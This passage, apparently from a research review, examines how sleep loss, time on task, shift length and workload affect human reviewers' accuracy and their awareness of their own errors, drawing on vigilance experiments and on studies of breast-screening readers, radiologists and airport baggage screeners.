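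Much of this would make sense if people who have missed a night's sleep lower their usual estimate of themselves by roughly the same amount on every task, as they might. Suppose a reviewer knows their normal accuracy and subtracts 15 points after a sleepless night. They would be overconfident by 15 points at spotting rare faults if their accuracy there had dropped by 30, and underconfident by 10 at following an argument if their accuracy there had dropped by only 5. Baranski and colleagues (2002) saw something like this in five men who stayed awake for 40 hours. The men increasingly overestimated themselves on a vigilance task, the kind of task that suffers most from sleep loss, and increasingly underestimated themselves on logical reasoning. In a 2023 study that Sundelin and colleagues cite, nurses coming off a night shift were pessimistic about their performance on a reaction-time test,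 though they had hardly slowed down.

The discount probably depends partly on how people feel. Dorrian and colleagues had people rate their own performance during 28 hours awake (2000) and a week of simulated night shifts (2003), and in both experiments people who felt more alert rated themselves higher. Feelings of effort would also explain why Boardman's participants were most pessimistic about the hardest sums. If the discount follows sleepiness, over two weeks of short nights it would grow for a few days and stop, while the lapses kept increasing. This last step is a guess, but it would explain how all-night studies can find that people underrate themselves when the two-week study suggests that they overrate themselves.

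### 182 people after one night

In the largest of these experiments, Sundelin and colleagues randomly assigned 182 healthy people, aged 18 to 45, to sleep normally at home or stay awake for a night in the laboratory. The next day everyone took five short tests on a phone, in the morning, after lunch and in the late afternoon. The tests covered reaction time, adding two-digit numbers, remembering words, remembering the order in which squares lit up, and naming the colour of a word that spelled a different colour. After each test, people rated how well they had done.

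The sleep-deprived group rated themselves lower, with 51% of their ratings at or above the overall median, against 68% for the rested group. As a group they were right to be more modest, since they did somewhat worse on most of the tests. But the drop in ratings doesn't match the drop in performance very closely. An earlier analysis of the same data found that sleep loss impaired performance on every test except the colour-naming one, yet the share of ratings at or above the median fell from 65% to 50% on that test too, as it would if sleep-deprived people lowered all their ratings regardless of how they did.

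Sleep-deprived and rested participants were almost equally poor at placing themselves on the correct side of the median, with accuracies of 55% and 59%. Sundelin and colleagues estimate a chance of well under 1% that sleep loss lowers this accuracy by 10 points or more, and a 21% chance that it lowers it by 5 points or more.

The small difference may mean that awareness survives a sleepless night. People did lower their ratings, and placing oneself above or below the median is a strange test of awareness because it requires some idea of how everyone else did. A person could know exactly how much their performance had declined without knowing whether they were in the top half. The difference may also reflect a floor effect, since even the rested group was close to guessing.

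The results for the separate tests support the second reading. For each test, the researchers estimated a range with a 90% chance of containing the true share of correct self-placements.

| Test | Rested | Sleep-deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering words | 63–73% | 57–67% |
| Remembering the order of squares | 62–73% | 54–64% |
| Adding numbers | 51–62% | 52–63% |
| Naming colours | 46–57% | 45–56% |
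| Reaction time | 44–55% | 41–52% |

On the two memory tests, rested people placed themselves clearly better than chance, and sleep-deprived people did so about 6 and 8 points less accurately. On the other three tests, rested people did about as well as guessing and sleep loss made little difference, as would happen with a floor effect. Averaging all five tests therefore mixes two that could reveal a loss of insight with three that probably couldn't. The comparison is exploratory and the ranges overlap, so it doesn't prove that sleep loss impairs insight. On the test with the squares, the chance of a loss of 10 points or more is 39%, much higher than the reassuring overall figure.

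Given the low scores in both groups, Sundelin and colleagues conclude that whole-test ratings like these may not be suitable for use at work, and this applies to people who have slept well too. They also cite Sallinen and colleagues (2013), who found that people's judgements poorly predicted their own impairment from sleep loss. Banks and Dinges suggest this would be hard to judge partly because people differ enormously in how badly sleep loss affects them. Some are badly impaired after mildly short nights, while others show almost no effect until the loss is severe. These differences seem to be stable, so the same people tend to be badly affected each time. If everyone lowers their self-rating by about the same amount after sleep loss, the people hit hardest will be the most overconfident, and their work most needs checking.

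### Noticing a particular mistake

Reviewers also need to know which of their decisions to doubt. The evidence that sleep loss impairs this ability is more consistent, although most of it comes from EEG recordings.

About a tenth of a second after someone presses a wrong key, the brain produces an electrical response called the error-related negativity, whether or not the person notices the mistake. A second response, the error positivity, follows at around 200 to 400 milliseconds and is larger when the person notices. Boardman and colleagues' review found that sleep loss weakened the error-related negativity in six of ten studies and the error positivity in five of nine. When they pooled the studies that reported enough data, both responses were weaker. A June 2026 review, *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, reaches much the same conclusion but describes the error positivity as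 more variable. Some studies found it larger in sleep-deprived people who were performing badly.

None of the studies in Boardman and colleagues' review asked people to report their mistakes as they made them, so a weaker signal might not mean that more mistakes went unnoticed. If the time tired people take to notice a mistake varies more, the signal averaged over many trials will look weaker even when the response on each trial is as strong as ever. But two small studies found that sleep-deprived people corrected fewer of their errors, which suggests that they failed to notice some.

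In 2024 Boardman and another team tested people's awareness of their errors, using the same task after one night without sleep and after three nights of restricted sleep. According to Sundelin and colleagues, people were less aware of their errors after the three short nights, but the sleepless night had no effect on awareness. The result needs repeating, but like the two-week experiment, it suggests that employers should worry more about repeated short nights, even though these seem milder than a night without sleep.

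These tasks provide limited evidence about reviewing. In most of them, people respond to arrows or hold back a key press, and they know the right answer almost as soon as they make a mistake. The equivalent for a reviewer would be clicking "approve" by accident. But a reviewer who overlooks a missing permission check has done what they meant to do and has no reason to feel that anything went wrong.

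Studies of confidence in wrong answers are more relevant to reviewers. Harrison and Horne (2000) tested people's memory for when they had seen something and found that they were more confident in their wrong answers after 35 hours awake. Mathew and colleagues (2019) found the same when they tested 15 men's memory for images after five nights of five hours' sleep. In Lust's (2013) doctoral dissertation, people who had slept four hours were more likely to say they had been right when they had made an error. If sleep-deprived reviewers behaved like this and escalated only the items they felt unsure of, they would miss more faults.

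Still, these studies are small, and Mathew's appeared only as a conference abstract. Boardman and colleagues reviewed work on confidence in 2021 and found no studies that controlled for task difficulty or for how readily people report high confidence. They recommend that researchers start using measures such as meta-d′.

### Stimulants and beliefs about working tired

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) tested whether stimulants make people overconfident during 64 hours without sleep. They gave 41 people, nearly all men, either a placebo or one of two stimulants, modafinil and amphetamine. People who took modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after a dose, but those who took amphetamine did not. If people judge their performance partly by how alert they feel, a drug could make them overconfident by increasing their alertness without restoring their accuracy.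 But both drugs keep people awake, so feeling more alert can't be the whole explanation.

Stimulants also complicate one of the few findings of overconfidence after long periods awake. Boardman and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which people judged their performance on a comparison task accurately for 54 hours and then became overconfident. Many of them had taken a stimulant, so sleep loss alone may not explain the overconfidence.

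Many office workers drink coffee, but Van Dongen and colleagues didn't allow their participants any. Their results therefore don't show how alert a reviewer would feel after a short night and three cups of coffee. Caffeine could widen the gap between how alert reviewers feel and how well they perform, or it could improve their performance enough to narrow that gap.

People also come to work with beliefs about how tiredness affects them. For *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation*, Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000) asked more than 30,000 airline crew and about 1,000 hospital staff whether they could still perform effectively at critical moments when tired. Among consultant surgeons, 70% said they could, compared with 47% of consultant anaesthetists and 26% of pilots.

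The survey didn't test anyone's performance, so it can't show that the surgeons were wrong. Some of them may have meant that an emergency wakes them up, which is often true for a few minutes. But biology is unlikely to explain such a large difference between surgeons and pilots. Airlines had spent years teaching crews about fatigue, and professional culture probably accounts for much of the rest. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that beliefs can change. Sundelin and colleagues similarly note that if people's ratings after sleep loss come from what they believe about sleep, teaching them about its effects could lower those ratings. But this would do little to show individual reviewers how badly they themselves are affected. Reviewing also has few critical moments to wake anyone up, and a serious fault could be in a routine change late in the afternoon.

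### Which failure follows which kind of night

After many short nights, the best-supported failure is that accuracy falls without a matching fall in confidence. The evidence is indirect because it mainly measures sleepiness rather than confidence, but the reduced awareness of errors after three short nights and the confident wrong answers after five also support this conclusion. In studies of a single short night, people do rate themselves somewhat lower, so confidence probably falls at first and then levels off while accuracy keeps falling. The two-week experiment therefore gives reason to doubt a reviewer who says "I've got used to six hours".

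After a night without sleep, people usually know that they are performing worse, and a reviewer who says they are unfit to work that day deserves to be believed. But they may lose the ability to tell which of their decisions are wrong. The weaker brain responses and the results on the two memory tests are signs of this, but Baranski's 16 men kept that ability for 46 hours, and the 2024 experiment found no loss of error awareness after one night. The concern is reasonable but has not yet been tested well. Until it has, it would be safer to have someone else recheck a sample of everything that reviewer approved, including the items they felt sure about.

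The least studied question is whether tired people act on what they know. Sundelin and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who feel sleepy and notice their driving getting worse are usually right, but much less is known about whether they then pull over.

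## Time on task: accuracy and confidence in the laboratory

Even a well-rested reviewer can get worse within a single session. Psychologists have studied this decline, the vigilance decrement, for about 80 years. They agree that it happens but still argue over what changes and why, and few have checked whether people notice it in themselves.

### How large the decline is

In Mackworth's clock test, the pointer moved once a second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in 100 was a target. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes how Mackworth varied the conditions. People who watched for two hours without a break got worse early and stayed worse, but those who rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. Waiting for a telephone message made others worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came after an hour and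 urged them to try harder. Warning people to expect more skips at a particular time had no effect.

In later experiments, at least half of the total decline usually came in the first 15 minutes, and the decline ended after 20 to 35 minutes. In demanding tasks, it can start within five minutes.

The best-known summary is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of these conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. To calculate this, See and colleagues divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last parts of the watch by the variation left after removing stable differences between people. This variation is usually smaller than the ordinary spread of scores, so 0.71 is probably larger than a standard effect size would be.

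The table gives the average effect for each kind of task, with the number of conditions in brackets.

| What people judged | Slow rate | Fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sights or sounds, with everything needed for the comparison present | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Digits or letters, with everything needed present | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Sights or sounds, against a standard held in memory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
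| Digits or letters, against a standard held in memory | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Reviewing code or text most resembles the tasks in the bottom row, because the reader compares symbols with an idea of what should be there, but that row has only eight conditions. The tasks also presented items much faster than most review work does. In an earlier classification by Parasuraman and Davies, the tasks in which sensitivity fell presented an item at least every 2.5 seconds. Someone clicking through permission prompts might approach that speed, but pull requests take much longer to read.

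### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

In 1963, two teams applied signal detection theory to the decline in detections over time. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a target but no worse at recognising one, whereas Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell targets from non-targets, fell. Swets reviewed about 30 more studies in 1977 and concluded that a stricter criterion for reporting a target almost always explained part of the loss in detections, and often all of it. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

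Parasuraman tried to identify which tasks reduce sensitivity. In one experiment, people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual. Sensitivity fell only among those listening for the louder tone, who had to compare each tone with the usual one from memory, and only when the sounds came 30 times a minute. Later, See and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell in many other kinds of task, including slow ones.

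Some of those losses may be artefacts of the calculation. Suppose an observer reports 90% of targets and 1% of non-targets, which gives a d′ of 3.6. The observer then becomes more reluctant and reports only 80% of targets, but can still tell the two apart as well as before. The false-alarm rate should drop to about 0.3%. But in a block with 75 non-targets, the observer will most likely make no false alarms at all. d′ is undefined when the rate is zero, so researchers often enter 1% instead. This gives a d′ of 3.2, which makes sensitivity appear to have fallen even though only the criterion has changed.

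Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. One group also saw some words for other animals, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, sensitivity seemed to fall. When they compared only the targets with the similar animals, the fall disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Critics replied that the team had overlooked much of the older evidence. Klein and Feltmate also think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far.

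A better method is to vary how obvious the targets are. An observer who is reluctant to report targets misses the faint ones but still reports the obvious ones, whereas one whose attention has lapsed can miss any target. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. The stricter criterion accounted for most of the decline. Lapses may matter in review out of proportion to their number, because a reviewer who approves an output without taking it in can miss even a glaring fault.

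A stricter criterion can have causes other than fatigue. According to one explanation, people start out expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate say that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. Reviewers who train on examples full of faults and then start real work could show the same decline in reports, and rest would not reverse it.

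The evidence from judgements about symbols is very uneven. In a 1984 experiment by Warm and colleagues, people looked at pairs of digits. Detection got worse over time when the rule for a target was simple, but improved when the rule was complicated. Other researchers failed to reproduce the improvement. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley gave 180 people a task a little closer to office work. For 12 minutes, participants saw four three-digit readings of network activity every 1.5 seconds and judged whether together they indicated an attack. One in five sets of readings indicated an attack.

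Between the first four minutes and the last four, the hit rate fell by only one percentage point and the false-alarm rate by just under one. The researchers' model suggested that lapses rose from 5% of screens to about 7%, but that people also got better at estimating the average of the readings, which roughly offset the lapses. A reviewer who is new to a project might also improve with practice while lapsing more often, and a steady overall score would hide the lapses.

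### Depletion and diversion

On the depletion account, watching for rare targets uses up a limited mental resource faster than the body can replace it. On the diversion account, the resource stays the same size, but people devote less of it to the task and more to their own thoughts. This may happen because their control over their attention weakens, or because concentrating on something dull no longer seems worth the effort.

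The two accounts predict different effects of rest and feedback. If the resource runs down, rest should restore performance. Feedback might make people try harder and raise their scores throughout, but the scores should still fall about as fast as they would without it. If attention drifts, anything that brings it back should help, even if it gives people no rest, so feedback could slow or stop the decline.

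Mackworth's half-hour break fits both the depletion and diversion accounts. The telephone message fits diversion better, since the watchers improved without resting. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline. Defenders of depletion can answer that the resource recovers a little even in half a minute, which makes their account hard to test with breaks alone.

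There is also direct evidence that people's minds wander more as their performance falls. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students spent ten minutes pressing a key for every digit except 3, with 15 pauses to rate their focus. From the first third of the task to the last, a measure of accuracy fell by about 7% and reported mind wandering rose by 26%. Students with larger increases in mind wandering also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48).

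This fits the diversion account, but depletion could also cause minds to wander. The more useful finding for reviewers may be that people's reports of mind-wandering gave some indication of how fast their performance was declining. The correlation is far from perfect, though, and the students were prompted about every 40 seconds to consider whether their minds had wandered, while a reviewer absorbed in a daydream might not think to check.

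### Does feedback stop the decline?

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports three experiments that tested the prediction about feedback. Students watched characters flash for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second. One in six was a zero, which they had to detect among Ds and backward Ds. The task paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters, and the feedback group saw a score, their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate, while the control group saw only a countdown.

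The first experiment had 595 participants and lasted nine minutes. d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. On the researchers' fitted lines, the hit rate dropped over the five blocks by about 13 percentage points in the control group and about 2 in the feedback group. Both groups had the same ten-second rests, so rest can't explain the difference.

The result is a little weaker than it first appears, because the feedback group improved after seeing their first score, which hides some of the later decline. From the second block to the fifth, performance fell in both groups, with effect sizes of −0.27 with feedback and −0.50 without. The feedback group had also received scores on other tests earlier in the session, including their rank against other people.

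The second experiment removed that complication and doubled the length of the task. This time, feedback considerably slowed the decline in hit rate but did not stop it. Among 99 participants, the hit rate fell by about 23 percentage points over 18 minutes without feedback and by about 7 with it, again estimated from the fitted lines.

In the third experiment, Robison and colleagues gave 281 students feedback throughout, for the first half only, or not at all, to see whether the benefit would last after the feedback stopped. The experiment couldn't answer that question because feedback had no benefit. All three groups declined at about the same rate, and their motivation fell by similar amounts.

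The failure was probably not due to chance, because the experiment had enough people to detect effects as large as the earlier ones. The researchers suspect that differences in ability explain it. The first two experiments used students at universities that admit most applicants, while the third took place at Notre Dame, which admits about 12%. The Notre Dame students scored more than a standard deviation higher on reasoning tests than the students in the first experiment. When the researchers pooled the first and third experiments, feedback helped low scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all.

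This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after the experiment had failed. The groups that differed in ability also came from different universities, so some other difference in the students or the setting could be responsible. Robison and colleagues suggest that people who reason well may already monitor themselves well enough not to need feedback. But the Notre Dame students still got worse as the task went on, so even if they monitored themselves well, this didn't prevent the decline.

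In many older studies, as in the two successes, feedback slowed the decline or even eliminated it, though Robison and colleagues also list several failures. It seems that feedback can help but that its effect on a new group is hard to predict. Professional reviewers may resemble the Notre Dame students more than the others, in which case the benefit could be small.

Feedback may work because people don't otherwise realise they are slipping. Robison and colleagues consider this possibility, but they never asked participants how well they thought they were doing. Some older experiments found that false feedback also helps if people believe it. A made-up score can't correct anyone's view of their accuracy, so feedback must work at least partly in some other way, perhaps by reminding people of the task.

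### The trade-off between accuracy and self-monitoring

Checking one's own performance might also use some of the attention that the task needs. Maniscalco and colleagues (2017) investigated this in four experiments in *Limited Cognitive Resources Explain a Trade-Off between Perceptual and Metacognitive Vigilance*. People saw two circles of visual noise flash on a screen for 33 milliseconds, said which one contained faint stripes, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They worked in blocks of around 100 judgements and four minutes, with breaks of up to a minute in between.

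The researchers compared the first half of each block with the second, combining all of a person's blocks. They calculated the change in d′ for finding the stripes and in meta-d′, the matching measure of how well people knew when they were wrong. If both abilities draw on the same evidence, the two should rise and fall together. In simulations of people whose confidence used all of that evidence, the two changes had an average correlation of 0.41. (It would be 1 without the random error that comes from using a limited number of judgements.)

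| Experiment | People analysed | How they gave confidence | Correlation between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | Rating after every judgement | −0.18 |
| 2 | 41 | Rating after every judgement | 0.07 |
| 3 | 20 | Rating, with none in the first half of every other block | −0.22 |
| 4 | 27 | Bet of 1 to 4 points, with none in the first half of every other block | −0.08 |

For experiments 3 and 4, the correlations come only from the blocks in which people gave their confidence every time. All four correlations are well below the simulations' benchmark of 0.41, and fewer than 1% of the simulated experiments produced a negative correlation. People's accuracy and their knowledge of their errors therefore seem to change separately. The word "trade-off" is harder to justify, because in samples this small, none of the four correlations is far enough from zero to show that one ability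 falls when the other rises. The simulated people also had near-perfect self-monitoring, unlike the real participants, so 0.41 may be too high a benchmark.

Experiments 3 and 4 provide better evidence that the two abilities compete. When people rated their confidence throughout a block, d′ fell by an average of 0.20 from the first half to the second. When they rated it only in the second half, d′ rose by 0.04. A fall of 0.20 would take someone who gets 75% right down to about 72%, a noticeable loss after four minutes of work. In experiment 4, people earned points for accurate betting and saw their results after each block, so lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the decline.

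Maniscalco and colleagues think that doing the task and judging one's own accuracy draw on a shared resource, partly located at the very front of the brain. In experiment 2, people with more grey matter there kept their accuracy up better during a block and were better at judging it early on. But the effect of leaving confidence ratings out of the first half of a block may have a simpler explanation. The task changed when the ratings began, and a change of task can itself revive attention.

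Robison and colleagues base another objection on an earlier experiment by Warm and colleagues, in which people periodically reported how well they thought they were doing. These reports reduced the decline about as much as real feedback did. If self-monitoring used up a resource the task needs, they should have made the decline worse. The two findings may be compatible, since an occasional report could refocus attention while a rating every two and a half seconds takes attention away from the task.

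Steady accuracy does not guarantee that people still know which of their answers are wrong. Accuracy and awareness of errors have also diverged with sleep loss. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied trained naval staff who searched sonar images with the help of automatic cues. Over 24 hours awake, the staff's accuracy held up, but their confidence became a poorer guide to their errors.

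### Rating every item

Asking reviewers to rate their confidence on every item would help a team decide what to recheck, but it could make the reviews less accurate. The effect seems to depend on when reviewers give the rating. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) asked people which of two squares held more dots. When people chose between "left" and "right", they got 79.2% correct. When they had to decide and express confidence in one step, with options such as "maybe left" and "definitely right", they got only 71.3%. When they rated their confidence afterwards, as a separate question, they got 79.8%.

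This is consistent with the results with the stripes, because participants in that task had two seconds to enter both answers, while the people counting dots had as long as they wanted. A review form that asks for "approve" or "reject" first and for confidence second, without a time limit, is therefore the safer design. Buttons labelled "probably fine" and "definitely fine" would combine the two steps in the way that lowered accuracy.

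In Bonder and Gopher's *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* (2019), people who rated their confidence during 200 practice trials were more accurate than other groups in a later test without ratings. A team could use confidence ratings during training and then ask for them on only some of the real items.

Reviewers may also stop giving their confidence ratings much thought. Matthews, Kikumoto and colleagues (2024) found in *Metacognition is mentally demanding* that people would give up part of a reward to avoid making precise confidence judgements. Confidence in one judgement also tended to carry over to the next, unrelated one, but less so when people were paid for accurate ratings. A reviewer with 200 items in a queue and no reward for careful ratings could easily click "90%" each time, making the ratings useless for deciding what to recheck.

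These tasks differ greatly from reading code or text, because a participant can't look again at a 33-millisecond flash, while a reviewer can reread a function. The stripes were also present on every trial, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people miss rare faults. A one-second confidence rating is a large part of a two-second judgement but a tiny part of a ten-minute code review, so the effect of rating that Maniscalco and colleagues measured should matter most for rapid permission prompts and least for long pull requests.

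Lapses probably carry over better, because they don't depend on how hard the item is to see. Attention also declines over time when people watch online lectures, according to research cited in *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality to reduce the sustained attention decrement*. Rereading helps only those reviewers who realise their mind has wandered.

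## Whether the decline appears in professional work

Trained people who search for rare faults at work usually keep finding them for an hour or more, which is unexpected given the laboratory experiments. They do work faster and flag fewer items as a session goes on. Errors also seem to rise on long, busy or night shifts, but the studies of these shifts are harder to interpret.

### Mammograms

In breast screening, a reader studies X-rays of a woman's breasts and decides whether to recall her for more tests. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer. In England, two readers judge each woman's images, working through them in batches, and colleagues settle any disagreement.

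If two readers check a batch of mammograms in the same order and both miss more towards the end, they will be at their worst on the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having the second reader go through the batch backwards helps. Their trial covered 360 readers at 46 centres and 1.19 million women, and software randomly chose the same or opposite order for each of about 37,700 batches. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. This result almost rules out the improvement the researchers had hoped for, which was one extra cancer found per 2,000 women.

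The most likely reason is that there was no decline to fix. Individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, though the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers did not yet know which cancers both readers had missed.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, reanalysed the trial's data after three years, by which time about 2,000 of the women had developed symptoms of a cancer that screening hadn't found. They also combined batches that a reader had gone through without a 20-minute break into sessions of up to 200 women. Detection still didn't change significantly over a session, but the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers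 recommend letting readers work in long, uninterrupted sessions if they want to.

A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a decline. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women. From the 10th woman to the 200th, that compounds to a fall of about 7%, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

A Norwegian study with more readings, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), found a small decline. It covered 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and 200th readings in a batch, the number of cancers found fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, or 10%. This result is compatible with the English one, although the English researchers contrast the two.

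The Norwegian figures also show what kind of decline occurred. The first two columns of percentages in this table come from the study's model, and d′ and the criterion are calculated from them.

| Position in batch | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 1.63 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 1.74 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 1.85 |

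Radiologists could tell cancers from healthy tissue (d′) almost as well at the 300th reading as at the 10th, but they needed more evidence before flagging anything (a higher criterion). In the English data, d′ also held steady while the criterion rose. So most of the change in breast screening seems to be in readers' willingness to flag, which also accounts for most of the decline in several laboratory analyses.

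Whether this is bad depends on how the harm from missed cancers compares with the harm from false alarms. With 450 cancers in every 100,000 readings, the move from the 10th position to the 150th would mean about 12 more misses and 1,100 fewer false alarms. In Norway a flag leads first to a discussion between colleagues, and fewer than half of those discussions end in a recall, so many false alarms do little harm. The second radiologist will also catch some of the extra misses. However, Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so these figures leave out cancers that both overlooked.

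The high rate of flags early in a session may be partly a warm-up effect. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the day, and their recall rate rose back to 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. A break seems to make readers more suspicious again without making them better at recognising cancer. That could still help a team that cares much more about misses than false alarms.

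Readers in the English study also chose when to stop. The pattern held in sessions of every length, but a reader who felt worn out after 60 women could take a break instead of continuing to a 150th while tired. The study is therefore good evidence that readers stay accurate when they want to carry on, but much weaker evidence about readers who have to.

### Long shifts, busy shifts and nights

Some radiologists work shifts much longer than a breast-screening session. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) examined a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Second readings and internal checks found 4,294 major errors in 2.9 million scans, or about 15 in 10,000. The errors came nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. Radiologists read an average of 119 scans on shifts with a major error, compared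 with 68 on all shifts.

The difference in volume looks alarming, but it is what one would expect if fatigue had no effect. A shift with 200 scans has twice as many chances of containing an error as a shift with 100, so the shifts with errors would be busier even if every scan carried the same risk. With a constant risk per scan, the average volume on shifts with an error would be roughly

mean + (standard deviation)² / mean = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121

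which is slightly more than the 119 that the researchers observed.

The timing of the errors is harder to attribute to other causes. If radiologists read at a steady pace and made errors at a steady rate through a 12-hour shift, the average error would come after six hours. But their pace may vary, so a fair test has to divide the errors in each hour by the scans read in that hour. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a much smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues that did use rates. Ten trainees working more than ten hours at a stretch made major errors in about 2% of the scans they read in the last two hours and 1% of those they read earlier.

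*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) provides the better evidence on daily volume because it reports errors per scan. At one American hospital, specialists in brain and spine imaging made 1.59 recorded errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 26 scans, and 2.58 on busier shifts. The rate peaked at 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans and fell to 2.07 on shifts of more than 90, but few shifts were that busy.

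Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. That seems too exact for this evidence, since they searched for the cutoffs that separated the error rates most clearly. They also didn't adjust for shift length or scan difficulty. More importantly, a radiologist who reads 80 scans in nine hours has less than seven minutes for each, while one who reads 26 in the same time has more than 20. Hurrying could cause all of the extra errors, even in radiologists who aren't tired. In that case, the remedy would be more time per scan, and extra breaks within the same shift would make things worse.

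Night work seems to matter most for difficult scans. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.9 million remote readings with the hospitals' final reports.

| Type of scan | Major errors by day | Evening | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Advanced | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.23% |

The rate of major errors on advanced scans is about 50% higher overnight than during the day, a difference of 8 per 10,000 scans. Lost sleep, the body clock, sicker patients and different staff could all contribute. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where colleagues corrected night reports no more often than daytime ones. Its night staff had 24 hours off before a shift and wrote 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day, so the lighter load may have offset the effect of working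 at night.

### Airport baggage

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport staff screening cabin bags should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who said the 20-minute limit probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance rather than research on baggage.

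Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested whether screeners can safely work for longer than 20 minutes. In a simulation, professional screeners worked for 60 minutes, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Neither group got worse at the task. Sterchi (2023) adds in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?* that the screeners without breaks reported slightly more distress.

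The 2023 study ran for four months at a working airport. Real weapons are too rare to calculate a hit rate from, so airports use software that plants errors by inserting pictures of weapons into the images of some passengers' bags. Screeners find out at once whether they caught one. The airport let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes.

The two groups caught almost the same share of planted weapons, 85.5% and 85.7%. With so few screeners, a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction is possible. Sessions in the first group lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the result is better evidence about half an hour of screening than about a full hour.

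Within those longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when bags arrived at a low or average rate but fell when they came quickly. In the researchers' fitted model, the hit rate at a high workload drops from about 87% fairly early in a session to about 81% fairly late. Meuter and Lacherez had found a similar pattern at another airport in 2016. Screeners there didn't get worse at slower rates, but above 5.4 images a minute they caught 94% of planted weapons at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled.

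The decline was greater when screeners were busy, which counts against boredom as the cause. A depleted mental resource fits the results better, but depletion should slow people down, and the screeners sped up and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser and colleagues favour the theory that people save effort by searching less thoroughly, especially when they are busy. They suggest raising the limit to 30 or 40 minutes, first in quiet rooms away from the checkpoint like the one they studied. High workloads affected only about 15% of images at this airport, so a longer limit might do little harm there and more at a busier one.

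### Decision fatigue

The problem discussed so far is that reviewers have trouble finding what they are looking for. Decision fatigue would instead affect how they choose, by pushing them towards the easiest option after many decisions in a row.

The most famous evidence comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose day was divided into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after each break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so they fell back on the default of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

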